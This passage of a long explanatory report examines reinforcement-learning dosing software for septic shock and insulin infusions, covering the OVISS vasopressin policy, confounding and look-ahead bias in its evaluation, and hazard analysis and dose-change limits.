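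The researchers divided each stay into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours after shock began. The state included blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. It did not include the source of the infection or when doctors had drained or removed it.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal for intensive care doctors, lists the points in the reward. A death subtracted 20 points, and each hour survived added 1. A fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours added 3. Falling lactate, a low blood pressure restored to 65 mmHg and a reduced norepinephrine dose each added 1.

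To learn from these points, the program used fitted Q-iteration. For each recorded hour it calculates a target:

target = r + 0.99 × max[Q(s′, start), Q(s′, wait)]

Here r is the reward for that hour, s′ is the patient's state an hour later, and Q is the current estimate of each choice's value. The program fits a model to predict the targets, uses it to update Q, and repeats. The Bottom Line noted that OVISS had no penalty to steer the program away from choices that no doctor had made for similar patients.

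The reward's point values are debatable. The Bottom Line calculated that a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warned that small hourly rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. The reward also favours vasopressin for letting doctors reduce norepinephrine, a known effect of the drug that may or may not help patients survive. It does not penalise side effects such as poor blood flow to the fingers or gut.

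### What the policy recommended

The policy would have given vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did, and usually when the patients were less ill. The table compares the policy with doctors' decisions in the 227 outside hospitals. The brackets after each median show the range that covers the middle half of patients.

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
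| Hours from the onset of shock | 5 (1–14) | 4 (1–8) |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| SOFA score at the start | 9 (6–12) | 7 (5–10) |
| Lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 (1.8–6.8) | 2.5 (1.7–4.9) |

So more than half of the patients would have received a drug that their doctors never gave them. Even when the policy recommended vasopressin and the doctors gave it, the recommended and actual start times fell in the same hour for only 338 of 2,362 patients (14%).

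### The argument from agreement

Kalimouttou and colleagues first used importance sampling, the reweighting method applied to the AI Clinician. The policy scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so there may have been no real difference.

Next they compared deaths between patients who were treated as the policy would have advised and patients who were not. Doctors differ in when they start vasopressin, so any given hour included patients of both kinds. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference in deaths reflects the treatment. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy's advice (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If the death rate were 40% without a match, it would be about 35% with one.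 The odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were about half as high (0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), while the odds of needing a ventilator did not differ.

The groups differed from the start, so the researchers weighted each patient by how unusual their treatment was for someone in that condition. If doctors start vasopressin in 20% of patients in a certain state, each patient who received it counts as five patients and each who did not counts as 1.25. The weighted groups then resemble each other on all the recorded information the researchers used.

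The researchers also ran checks that should show no effect. For example, agreement with the algorithm should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd- or even-numbered hour, and they found no clear link (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is only partly reassuring, because the interval is wide enough to include an error as large as the reported benefit, though in the opposite direction.

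The main result was also sensitive to training choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

### Lower mortality from a treatment with no effect

Suppose the timing of vasopressin makes no difference. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are mild cases with 10% mortality and 500 are severe cases with 40% mortality. Doctors happen to treat 80% of the mild cases as the policy recommends, but only 20% of the severe ones.

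| | Treated as recommended | Treated otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Severe cases | 100 patients, 40 deaths | 400 patients, 160 deaths |
| All | 500 patients, 80 deaths (16%) | 500 patients, 170 deaths (34%) |

Mortality is less than half as high when doctors agree with the algorithm, even though following its policy saved nobody. Comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe cases removes the difference. The weighting in OVISS has much the same effect, as long as the records show which patients were severely ill.

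A much weaker hidden difference would be enough to produce the OVISS result. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half have a 25% risk of death and half have a 50% risk. Doctors follow the policy for 60% of the lower-risk half and 40% of the higher-risk half. Mortality is then 35% when doctors follow the policy and 40% when they don't, an odds ratio of 0.81.

Kalimouttou and colleagues gauged this danger with an E-value, the strength an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain a result away:

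E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

RR is the ratio of the two risks, inverted if necessary so that it exceeds 1. When deaths are common, statisticians approximate it by the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 1/0.81 is about 1.11, which gives the published E-value of 1.46. A factor that made both agreement and survival 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the whole benefit. By the same formula, one that made both about 1.27 times as likely could shift the confidence interval to include no effect. The model did not include prompt antibiotics or early drainage of an abscess, either of which might matter that much.

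The bias could make the policy look better or worse than it is. The policy recommended vasopressin for most patients, while doctors kept the drug for sicker ones, so patients for whom both agreed on starting it may have been more likely to die, which would hide a benefit. But a team that starts vasopressin early may also watch the patient more closely, a possibility Kalimouttou and colleagues raise, and this could exaggerate any benefit. We can't tell from the records which effect is larger.

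Following a different rule has also been associated with lower mortality. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not, and the difference persisted after adjustment for severity. Yet in more than half of cases, the OVISS policy starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose below 0.25, which would violate this protocol. The two rules still overlap, since in about two-thirds of the departures from the protocol, doctors withheld vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses. Both findings could be correct, but both could also arise because patients who fit a protocol tend to be easier to treat.

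### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study that proposed the six-step checklist, traced a similar problem to the reward. Its author, Kihun Rhee, trained policies on 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals to choose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The main reward was based on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 in reward (p = 0.0002), only about 0.06 points on the disability scale. Yet the E-value for this result was 18.37, far higher than in OVISS.

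Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. A patient with a mild stroke who is expected to end at 1, and does, earns a better reward than a patient with a severe stroke who is expected to end at 4 and ends at 3, although only the second did better than expected. He therefore trained another model to predict each outcome from information recorded before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The first patient then scores zero and the second scores above zero.

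Correcting both parts of the reward in this way reduced the policy's advantage to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no benefit. When the outcome was disability measured after a year, the correction changed an apparent gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, perhaps a quarter of it, but *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that the effect was still tiny after allowing for this. The high E-value did not rule out this problem because it concerns factors missing from the records, and the problem here came from recorded severity in the reward.

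OVISS also rewarded survival without subtracting each patient's expected outcome, so the same doubt applies to its 31-point advantage. That doubt applies less to the odds ratio, because the researchers calculated it from deaths and adjusted for recorded severity.

### Is the benefit plausible?

Murray and colleagues thought the mortality benefit was larger than earlier research suggested. They cited a pooled analysis of randomized trials of vasopressin and related drugs, in which the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group (interval 0.87 to 1.04). They added that earlier trials may have missed a benefit that depends on timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at making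 these decisions.

Kalimouttou and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these comments. They had already conceded several of the points in their paper, including that data on the source of infection were missing and that a randomized trial is needed before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

### A narrow recommendation is easier to check

Whatever its effect on survival, advice to start vasopressin or wait is easier to oversee than new doses of fluid and vasopressor every few hours, because the doctor already faces the question and knows the arguments on both sides. Doctors also commonly give vasopressin at a fixed rate, which limits the harm from a bad recommendation. The patient may get a standard dose too early, too late or without needing it, but not a tenfold overdose. Starting too early could still be dangerous. Among the patients in de Nadal's study whose doctors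 departed from the protocol, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, developed in 47% of those who started early and 13% of those who started late or never, although only 19 patients started early.

The OVISS policy is narrow, but nobody can read it as a rule. The researchers used Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a recommendation, and found that the most important inputs were time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. A doctor can see from these values that the norepinephrine dose mattered, but not whether a slightly lower dose would have changed the recommendation. With a rule such as "start at 0.25", a nurse can check it against the pump, and a colleague can explain why it does not suit a particular patient.

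A simple rule might also work nearly as well as a policy that recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules, and all were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own decisions. But those rules called for the drug only at a lactate above 4, a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, or low blood pressure at least 12 hours into shock. Murray and colleagues considered them clinically irrelevant and suggested a lactate above 2, a dose above 0.25 or six hours from onset instead. Without a comparison with those alternatives, it is unclear what doctors gain from a policy that is harder to question.

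### A trial in which doctors can say no

To test the policy, researchers would randomly assign patients, or whole hospitals for a month at a time, to care with or without its advice. Assigning whole hospitals would keep doctors from applying advice they saw for one patient to another in the comparison group. The software would also run in the comparison group, but doctors would not see its advice, so researchers could measure how often usual care matched it.

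Doctors must be free to decline the advice, and the analysis must keep every patient in the assigned group whether or not the doctor accepted it (intention-to-treat analysis). Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors declined it would bring back the problem in the worked example, because doctors decline for reasons related to how ill the patient is.

But refusals make a benefit harder to detect. Suppose the advice would cut mortality from 40% to 35% if every doctor followed it. A trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the advice changes treatment in only half of the patients, the expected difference shrinks to 2.5 percentage points and the trial needs about 12,000. Dividing 2.5 by one half recovers the five-point effect among patients whose treatment changed, but only if the advice affects patients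 solely through vasopressin. That may not be true, because an alert could also help by sending a doctor back to the bedside. Researchers should also record the reason for each refusal and have specialists judge it without knowing the patient's outcome.

A trial of fixed thresholds has already handled refusals similarly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switched every month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4 µg/kg/min, or the equivalent in other vasopressors. The default order included the assigned threshold, and after a doctor signed the order, the nurse started vasopressin when the dose of the other vasopressors reached that threshold. Doctors could choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out, but their patients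 still counted in the assigned group.

The trial enrolled 3,959 patients, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor other outcomes. This is the best evidence so far against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors should start vasopressin sooner in most patients. It does not refute the learned policy, which also uses lactate, organ failure and time, and might identify the patients who benefit. But any benefit would now have to come from selecting the right patients, and the OVISS policy selected nearly all patients.

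No trial of the learned policy appears to have begun by early December 2026. The researchers plan to introduce it in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*. The closest study is a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. Software in the electronic record randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin, and the pilot will measure how often doctors start the drug within the assigned dose range.

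## Timing errors in training records that lead to wrong doses

Sicker patients get different treatment, so differences in how sick patients were may have looked like drug effects in the evaluations of the AI Clinician and the OVISS policy. Another error can arise before training, when researchers convert hospital charts into the regular time steps that most reinforcement learning methods use. The conversion can reverse cause and effect, so that a high glucose reading appears to result from the insulin a nurse gave to treat it.

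### Cutting a chart into intervals

Nurses and doctors act at irregular times. A nurse may test a patient's glucose three times in an hour after a bad result and then not for four hours. Researchers usually divide each stay into equal intervals, average the readings in each interval and combine the doses, which is called binning. The AI Clinician's four-hour intervals became the usual choice for sepsis. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data that had been converted to regular time intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one accounted for the actual gaps between decisions.

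Consider an invented patient on an insulin drip at 2 units an hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Glucose 130 mg/dL |
| 10:30 | Glucose 140 |
| 12:30 | Glucose 250 |
| 12:44 | Nurse raises insulin from 2 to 5 units an hour |
| 14:30 | Glucose 180 |
| 15:45 | Glucose 110 |

With four-hour intervals starting at 08:00 and 12:00, the average glucose is 135 in the first interval and 180 in the second. The average insulin rate is 2 units in the first and about 4.5 in the second, because the new rate ran for most of that interval. Suppose glucose then averages 110 from 16:00 to 20:00. The researchers still have to decide which glucose value the nurse was responding to, and their choice determines what the software learns.

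| | Glucose before | Insulin rate | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 250 | 5 | 110 |
| Glucose and insulin from the same interval | 180 | 4.5 | 110 |
| Glucose from the interval before the insulin | 135 | 4.5 | 180 |

Taking the glucose and the insulin rate from the same interval gives the software readings from after the nurse's decision. The average of 180 includes two readings taken after the rate change, when the extra insulin was already working, so it doesn't match the glucose the nurse saw at 12:44. From many such records, software could learn to give 4.5 units at a glucose of 180, although the nurse chose a similar rate for a glucose of 250. A patient with a glucose of 180 would then get too much insulin.

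Researchers call this look-ahead bias. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, May 2026) recommends pairing each treatment with the readings from the interval before it. This shifted alignment guarantees that every reading in the state came before the treatment, but it can introduce a different error. In the last row, the reading of 250 that prompted the nurse to act is now in the "after" column. The nurse therefore appears to have more than doubled the insulin when the patient's glucose was a healthy 135, and glucose appears to have risen afterward.

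### From a reversed record to a wrong dose

Such reversals would add only a little noise if they were rare. Frost and colleagues measured how common they are in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in the newer version of the Boston database. They found 39,342 pairs in which a glucose reading above 180 was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 pairs, a reading below 70 was followed by a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

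The researchers used the shifted alignment, which reversed the order of any reading and change that fell in the same interval. More than 70% of pairs fell in the same interval even when intervals were one hour long, and the share grew with longer intervals. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If readings come at random times, a change 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour interval unless the reading comes in the last 14 minutes of the hour, so 77% of such pairs are reversed. With four-hour intervals, 94% are reversed.

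The reversal is most dangerous when glucose is low. Suppose 1,000 patients begin an interval with a glucose of about 100 and insulin running at 2 units an hour. That rate is too high for 200 of them, so their glucose drops below 70 and their nurses stop the drip. The other 800 stay in range and their drips continue. The true risk of low glucose at 2 units an hour is 20%, but in the shifted records low glucose follows all 200 stopped drips and none of the 800 that continued. Software trained on these records would estimate no risk of low glucose at 2 units an hour and a 100% risk from stopping insulin. It would recommend 2 units an hour even if 1 unit would have kept nearly everyone in range.

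*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) showed in an early simulation that software can get the direction of an effect wrong. Schulam and Saria generated data from a mathematical model of a spring, kept one measurement in five, and made an action more likely when recent measurements were low. They then estimated the action's effect from data averaged over intervals, or bins, of different lengths. With the two longest intervals, the models got the direction of one of the action's effects wrong. The error disappeared when the actions no longer depended on the measurements. Schulam and Saria concluded that binning causes a form of confounding because it discards the values and times that prompted the action. This information was in the records before averaging, unlike frailty or an abscess that nobody charted.

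Frost and colleagues counted two other effects of averaging in the insulin records. Averaging hid many episodes of high or low glucose, since readings of 50 and 150, for example, become a normal 100. Many intervals also contained two or more insulin changes, which binning merged into a single dose that no nurse had chosen.

### A trial on simulated patients

Real records cannot show how much harm these errors would do, so Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. Its 30 virtual patients were 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They used 18 of the patients for training, 6 to tune the software and 6 for the final test.

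The researchers first trained a program by trial and error inside the simulator and stopped at a version that was competent but well short of its best. This program stood in for the clinicians. Each insulin rate it set ran for 10 minutes to 2 hours before the next decision. They recorded 10 million steps and made several versions of the records. One kept the real decision times, one treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, and two used the shifted alignment and averaged everything over two-hour or four-hour intervals.

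The researchers trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded doses. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning search for better doses while staying close to the recorded ones. The researchers trained each combination 50 times, then used the resulting policies to treat the six test patients for up to 48 simulated hours.

With real decision times, both Q-learning methods beat the simulated clinician that had generated the data. With four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician and scored up to 60% lower than when trained on unprocessed records. Two-hour intervals did less damage, but no policy trained on them beat the simulated clinician. When behavioural cloning learned from averaged records, nearly every simulated stay ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600, levels that would probably kill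 a real patient. A badly chosen reward can't explain this failure, because behavioural cloning doesn't use the reward.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Developers would want to discover such a failure before a trial. To see whether they could, Frost and colleagues scored each policy from the stored records by fitted Q-evaluation, a common alternative to importance sampling. It resembles the fitted Q-iteration used to train the OVISS policy, but it estimates the value of a policy that is already fixed. For each recorded decision it calculates a target:

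target = r + γ^Δt × Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward until the next decision, Δt is the time until that decision, s′ is the patient's state at that point, and π(s′) is the dose that the policy under test would give in that state. Fitted Q-iteration would instead use the dose with the highest estimated value. The program again fits Q to the targets in repeated rounds, and the policy's score is the average of Q over the patients' starting states.

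Fitted Q-evaluation does not multiply probabilities over a whole stay, so it can use records in which doctors departed from the policy at some point. This is useful when few records match the policy throughout. In the South Korean stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21%, about a fiftieth of the study's minimum, which left fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic choice. Its estimates were also much more conservative than those read directly from the model that had trained the policy, which were 5 to 131 times as large.

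The weakness of fitted Q-evaluation is that it assumes each recorded next state is correct. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose an interval scores 1 if the patient avoids low glucose and 0 otherwise. Every record in which insulin continued at 2 units scores 1, so fitted Q-evaluation gives that dose a value of 1, although its true value is 0.8. The software learned to recommend the dose from the same reversed records, so the evaluation repeats the error and makes the dose look like a good choice.

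Something similar seems to have happened in the simulated trial. On unprocessed records, the predictions for both Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate. On averaged records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, and policies that looked like clear improvements were no better than the simulated clinician, or worse. Frost and colleagues think the algorithms had selected doses that looked good only because of the distortion. Scoring the policies from the starting states of six test patients held back from training did not expose the error. Holding back patients is a standard safeguard, but it can't reveal a mistake that researchers have made in every patient's records.

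In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) worked out mathematically which details a dataset must keep so that a policy can be evaluated from it. Take two groups of patients with an average glucose of 180, one steady and one rising fast. Suppose nurses raise the insulin for 20% of the steady patients and 80% of the rising ones, and the new policy would raise it for all of them. In a correct evaluation, each steady patient whose insulin was raised has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each such rising patient has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the data show only "180" for both groups, nobody can tell which weight applies. Lee and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, the data can determine a policy's value in general only if all patients whose records look identical have the same weights. Otherwise, collecting records from more patients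 does not remove the uncertainty.

### Shorter intervals

Shorter intervals are the obvious remedy. If each lasted 10 minutes, a typical insulin change would come at least one interval after the reading that prompted it. The shifted alignment would also use more recent information. With four-hour intervals, it can pair a treatment at 15:59 with a reading from 08:00, nearly eight hours earlier.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared intervals of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from the Boston database. They used the shifted alignment, the same patients and the same training procedure for every interval. They also devised a way to convert doses between interval lengths, so that they could test a policy trained on two-hour records against one-hour records, for example. Under one of the two training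 methods they tried, policies trained on one-hour and two-hour intervals did best overall. Under the other, no interval length was consistently better.

The differences in score were small. Survival earned a reward of 100, and the doctors' own treatment scored 94.1. On one-hour records, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 (95% confidence interval 94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4), so the intervals overlap.

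Shorter steps also leave less usable data for importance sampling, because an 80-hour stay has 80 one-hour steps at which the doctors and the policy can disagree, but only 10 eight-hour steps. Under the better training method, the effective sample size was between 306 and 341 patients with eight-hour steps and between 26 and 50 with one-hour steps, from a test set of roughly 2,750. Researchers who shorten the interval to describe patients more faithfully may therefore have only a few dozen patients' worth of data for evaluating the policy.

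Sun and Tang acknowledged that their policies' doses differed substantially from the doctors', which might limit the policies' use. They also left out stays shorter than eight hours. More seriously, they had to compare the policies by off-policy evaluation on binned records, where Frost and colleagues found the estimates too optimistic. Sun and Tang used importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, the second of which Frost and colleagues also tested. The simulated trial concerned diabetes rather than sepsis, so its result may not carry over, but Sun and Tang's scores still can't establish which interval is safest for patients.

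When training records are divided into very short intervals, the software's recommendations can depend on more frequent dose changes than happen in practice. It may recommend a high rate for 10 minutes, to be lowered soon afterwards, but at a real bedside that rate might run for two hours. In the simulated trial, fitted Q-evaluation was accurate on the version with a decision every 10 minutes, but only implicit Q-learning improved on the simulated clinician, and only modestly. The policies did disappointingly even when the simulator allowed a new decision every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulated because a two-hour infusion had become 12 separate decisions, each of which could put the patient in a state unlike those in the training records.

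Some researchers still use long time steps. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), a sepsis study from July, uses four-hour steps and reuses preprocessing code from earlier work. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study from August, models steroid decisions at 24-hour intervals. That interval suits a treatment that doctors review daily better than it would suit insulin, but the researchers acknowledge that it may miss rapid deterioration and short-lived side effects.

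### Keeping the real decision times

The alternative is to leave the times unbinned. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that fixed time steps don't suit medicine, and adapted offline learning to decisions made at uneven times. Each decision keeps its actual duration, and the discount depends on the time elapsed. With a discount factor of 0.999 per minute, the value of the patient's state at the next decision is weighted at 97% if that decision comes after half an hour and 79% if after four hours. An ordinary fixed discount would weight both equally.

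*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) describes a publicly released dataset of this kind, with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. Every glucose reading counts as a decision point, because that is when a nurse would be most likely to ask software for a dose. The nurse's response is what was done with the insulin from 5 minutes before the reading to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next reading if that came sooner. The nurse either kept the rate, stopped the insulin or changed the rate by a certain amount. In the invented patient's record, the reading of 250 at 12:30 would be the state and the increase at 12:44 would be the action, so the two would be in the right order.

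The dataset still involves judgement. Its time limit excludes some important decisions, such as when a nurse lowers the insulin an hour after a reading because tube feeding has stopped. The dataset also omits changes of more than 5.5 units an hour, to keep software within safer adjustments, so it has little information on emergencies that call for large changes. Actual times help only if they are recorded accurately, and a busy nurse may chart a rate change well after making it. They also don't remove ordinary confounding. Nurses test unstable patients more often, so the gap between readings is a sign of how ill someone is.

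The simulated trial did not include this last problem, because its decision times were random, whereas a real nurse comes back sooner when something looks wrong. The simulated patients were also simpler than real ones, described only by glucose, insulin, time of day and food. Frost and colleagues accept that this may have made binning look more harmful than it would be in a hospital, where other measurements could make up for some of the lost detail.

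The experiment also tested only model-free methods, which learn the value of each dose directly from the records. The AI Clinician is model-based, and reversed records would also distort its estimates of how patients move between states, but the experiment does not show by how much. The experiment is strong evidence that binning can ruin a policy without the evaluation revealing it, though it is unknown how often this has happened in published systems.

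### Could a clinician see the error?

Nurses can sometimes catch a wrong dose caused by a timing error in the training records. If glucose is 250 and rising and the software recommends less insulin, most nurses would refuse. The error in the example with 1,000 patients is much harder to notice. Glucose is 100, the insulin drip is running at 2 units an hour, and the software recommends leaving it there. Every figure on the screen is correct and the dose is ordinary. An explanation listing the most important inputs would name glucose and the current rate, just as it would for a sound recommendation. The mistake is in records that researchers processed years earlier, which the nurse cannot inspect.

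Experience with the software would not help nurses much in noticing such an error either. If a timing error doubled the share of patients with severe low glucose from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A nurse sees far fewer patients, has no comparison group, and would probably attribute each episode to the patient's illness.

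Developers are best placed to catch the error. They can compare a sample of binned records with the original charts to check that causes still come before effects. They can also test what the trained software predicts when the insulin rate is increased. Insulin lowers glucose, so if the software predicts a rise, something is wrong with the data. This test is much less useful for fluids in sepsis, because doctors do not know whether more or less fluid would help a given patient survive.

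## Hazard analysis and dose limits for a sepsis system

Developers can check a dosing system's data and predictions and still overlook a way it could hurt a patient. Safety engineers therefore work backwards from a possible harm to its possible causes. Engineers at the University of York did this for sepsis dosing software, first with an intensive care doctor in Bradford and then with the AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London.

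### From a workflow to requirements

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, modelled the care of a sepsis patient as a series of steps, from the first screening to the nurse giving the drugs. In their workflow, the doctor chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, sees the software's doses, and then makes a final decision. Most advisory software shows its recommendation straight away, but asking for the doctor's own dose first lets researchers measure how far the software changes it, which helps them detect automation bias. Jia and colleagues would drop this step once trust in the software was established, although researchers would then lose the measurement just as doctors came to rely on the software more.

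Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then looked for hazards using a method derived from the chemical industry. In this method, a team asks what would happen if someone left out each step or did it needlessly, too early, too late or wrongly. For vasopressors they listed six hazards: no drug, an unneeded drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay. They did not consider giving the drug too early, because researchers were still studying whether earlier vasopressors help; a hazard analysis can cover only harms that doctors already recognize.

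The team traced the sudden change in dose to 19 possible causes. Some have nothing to do with the software, such as a kinked line or a nurse's arithmetic error. Others corrupt its inputs, such as test results from the wrong patient. One requires the software to recommend a sharp change and the doctor to accept it, perhaps through automation bias. Five lie in the software's design and training, and the team wrote a requirement for each.

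| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The state leaves out something important | The state must hold enough information to control sudden dose changes |
| The reward is too crude | The reward must recognize the outcome that doctors want |
| Training does not discourage hazardous doses | The training formula must penalise hazardous behaviour |
| The developers tuned the training settings badly | They must tune them on a separate group of patients |
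| The training records are unsuitable | They must select patients by a recognized definition of sepsis |

A more general requirement, with no numerical limit, was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". The last requirement in the table covers only which patients to include, so it is narrower than the cause it addresses. Records could meet it and still pair treatments with the wrong readings, as binned insulin records do.

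### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a change in the infusion rate soon affects the patient. A sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Staff therefore change the dose gradually. Software that picks the best dose for the patient's current state, without considering the previous dose, can recommend sharp changes.

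Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for such jumps in a system they had adapted from earlier work by the AI Clinician's developers. The system chose among five vasopressor levels, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. Doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high, so the researchers classed a jump between the lowest and highest levels as dangerous. Of 2,160 test patients, 57 (2.6%) had experienced that jump, up or down, under their doctors' care, while 756 (35%) would have experienced it under the software's policy.

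An earlier check had not revealed this problem. In a simple comparison, patients whose doses were closest to the software's had the lowest mortality. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy was effective, but later called the same policy potentially unsafe. The OVISS study also used agreement with the policy as evidence, but adjusted for severity.

They then retrained the software with two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the error that training tries to minimize:

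penalty = λ × max(|new dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty, which applies only to the part of a dose change above 0.75. Two invented dose sequences illustrate this.

| Step | First sequence: dose | Part above 0.75 | Second sequence: dose | Part above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.786 | 0 |
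| 4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

The second sequence incurs no penalty, although the dose rises almost twentyfold between steps 2 and 3, because the change of 0.746 is just under the limit. A much stricter limit would need more dose levels, since even the most gradual increase to the top level includes a single step from 0.27 to 0.786.

After retraining, 170 patients (8%) would have had a jump between the lowest and highest levels. That is 77.5% fewer than before, but still about three times as many as under the doctors. In their 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues judged this close enough to clinician practice to meet the requirement. The requirement sets no figure, so others could reasonably disagree. The researchers made both changes together, so it is unclear which had more effect.

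The limit reduced the software's estimated reward from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors, so about three-quarters of its apparent advantage disappeared. The software recommended vasopressors 24% of the time, down from 38%, while the doctors gave them 15% of the time. Jia and colleagues estimated these rewards from a model of the records, so the estimates have the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. If they are roughly right, much of the original policy's advantage was associated with dose changes that doctors seldom make.

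### Four unsafe scenarios

Festor and colleagues analysed the AI Clinician using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that links each hazard to a software requirement and to evidence that the software meets it. Festor and Komorowski explained in the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that the AI Clinician had no built-in rules to stop obviously dangerous recommendations. The doctors on the team therefore described four scenarios in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of a treatment.

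The definitions use mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart. CVP is a rough and disputed guide to whether a patient needs fluid. The table also shows how often the doctors in the Boston records made each unsafe decision when a patient met the condition.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
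|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

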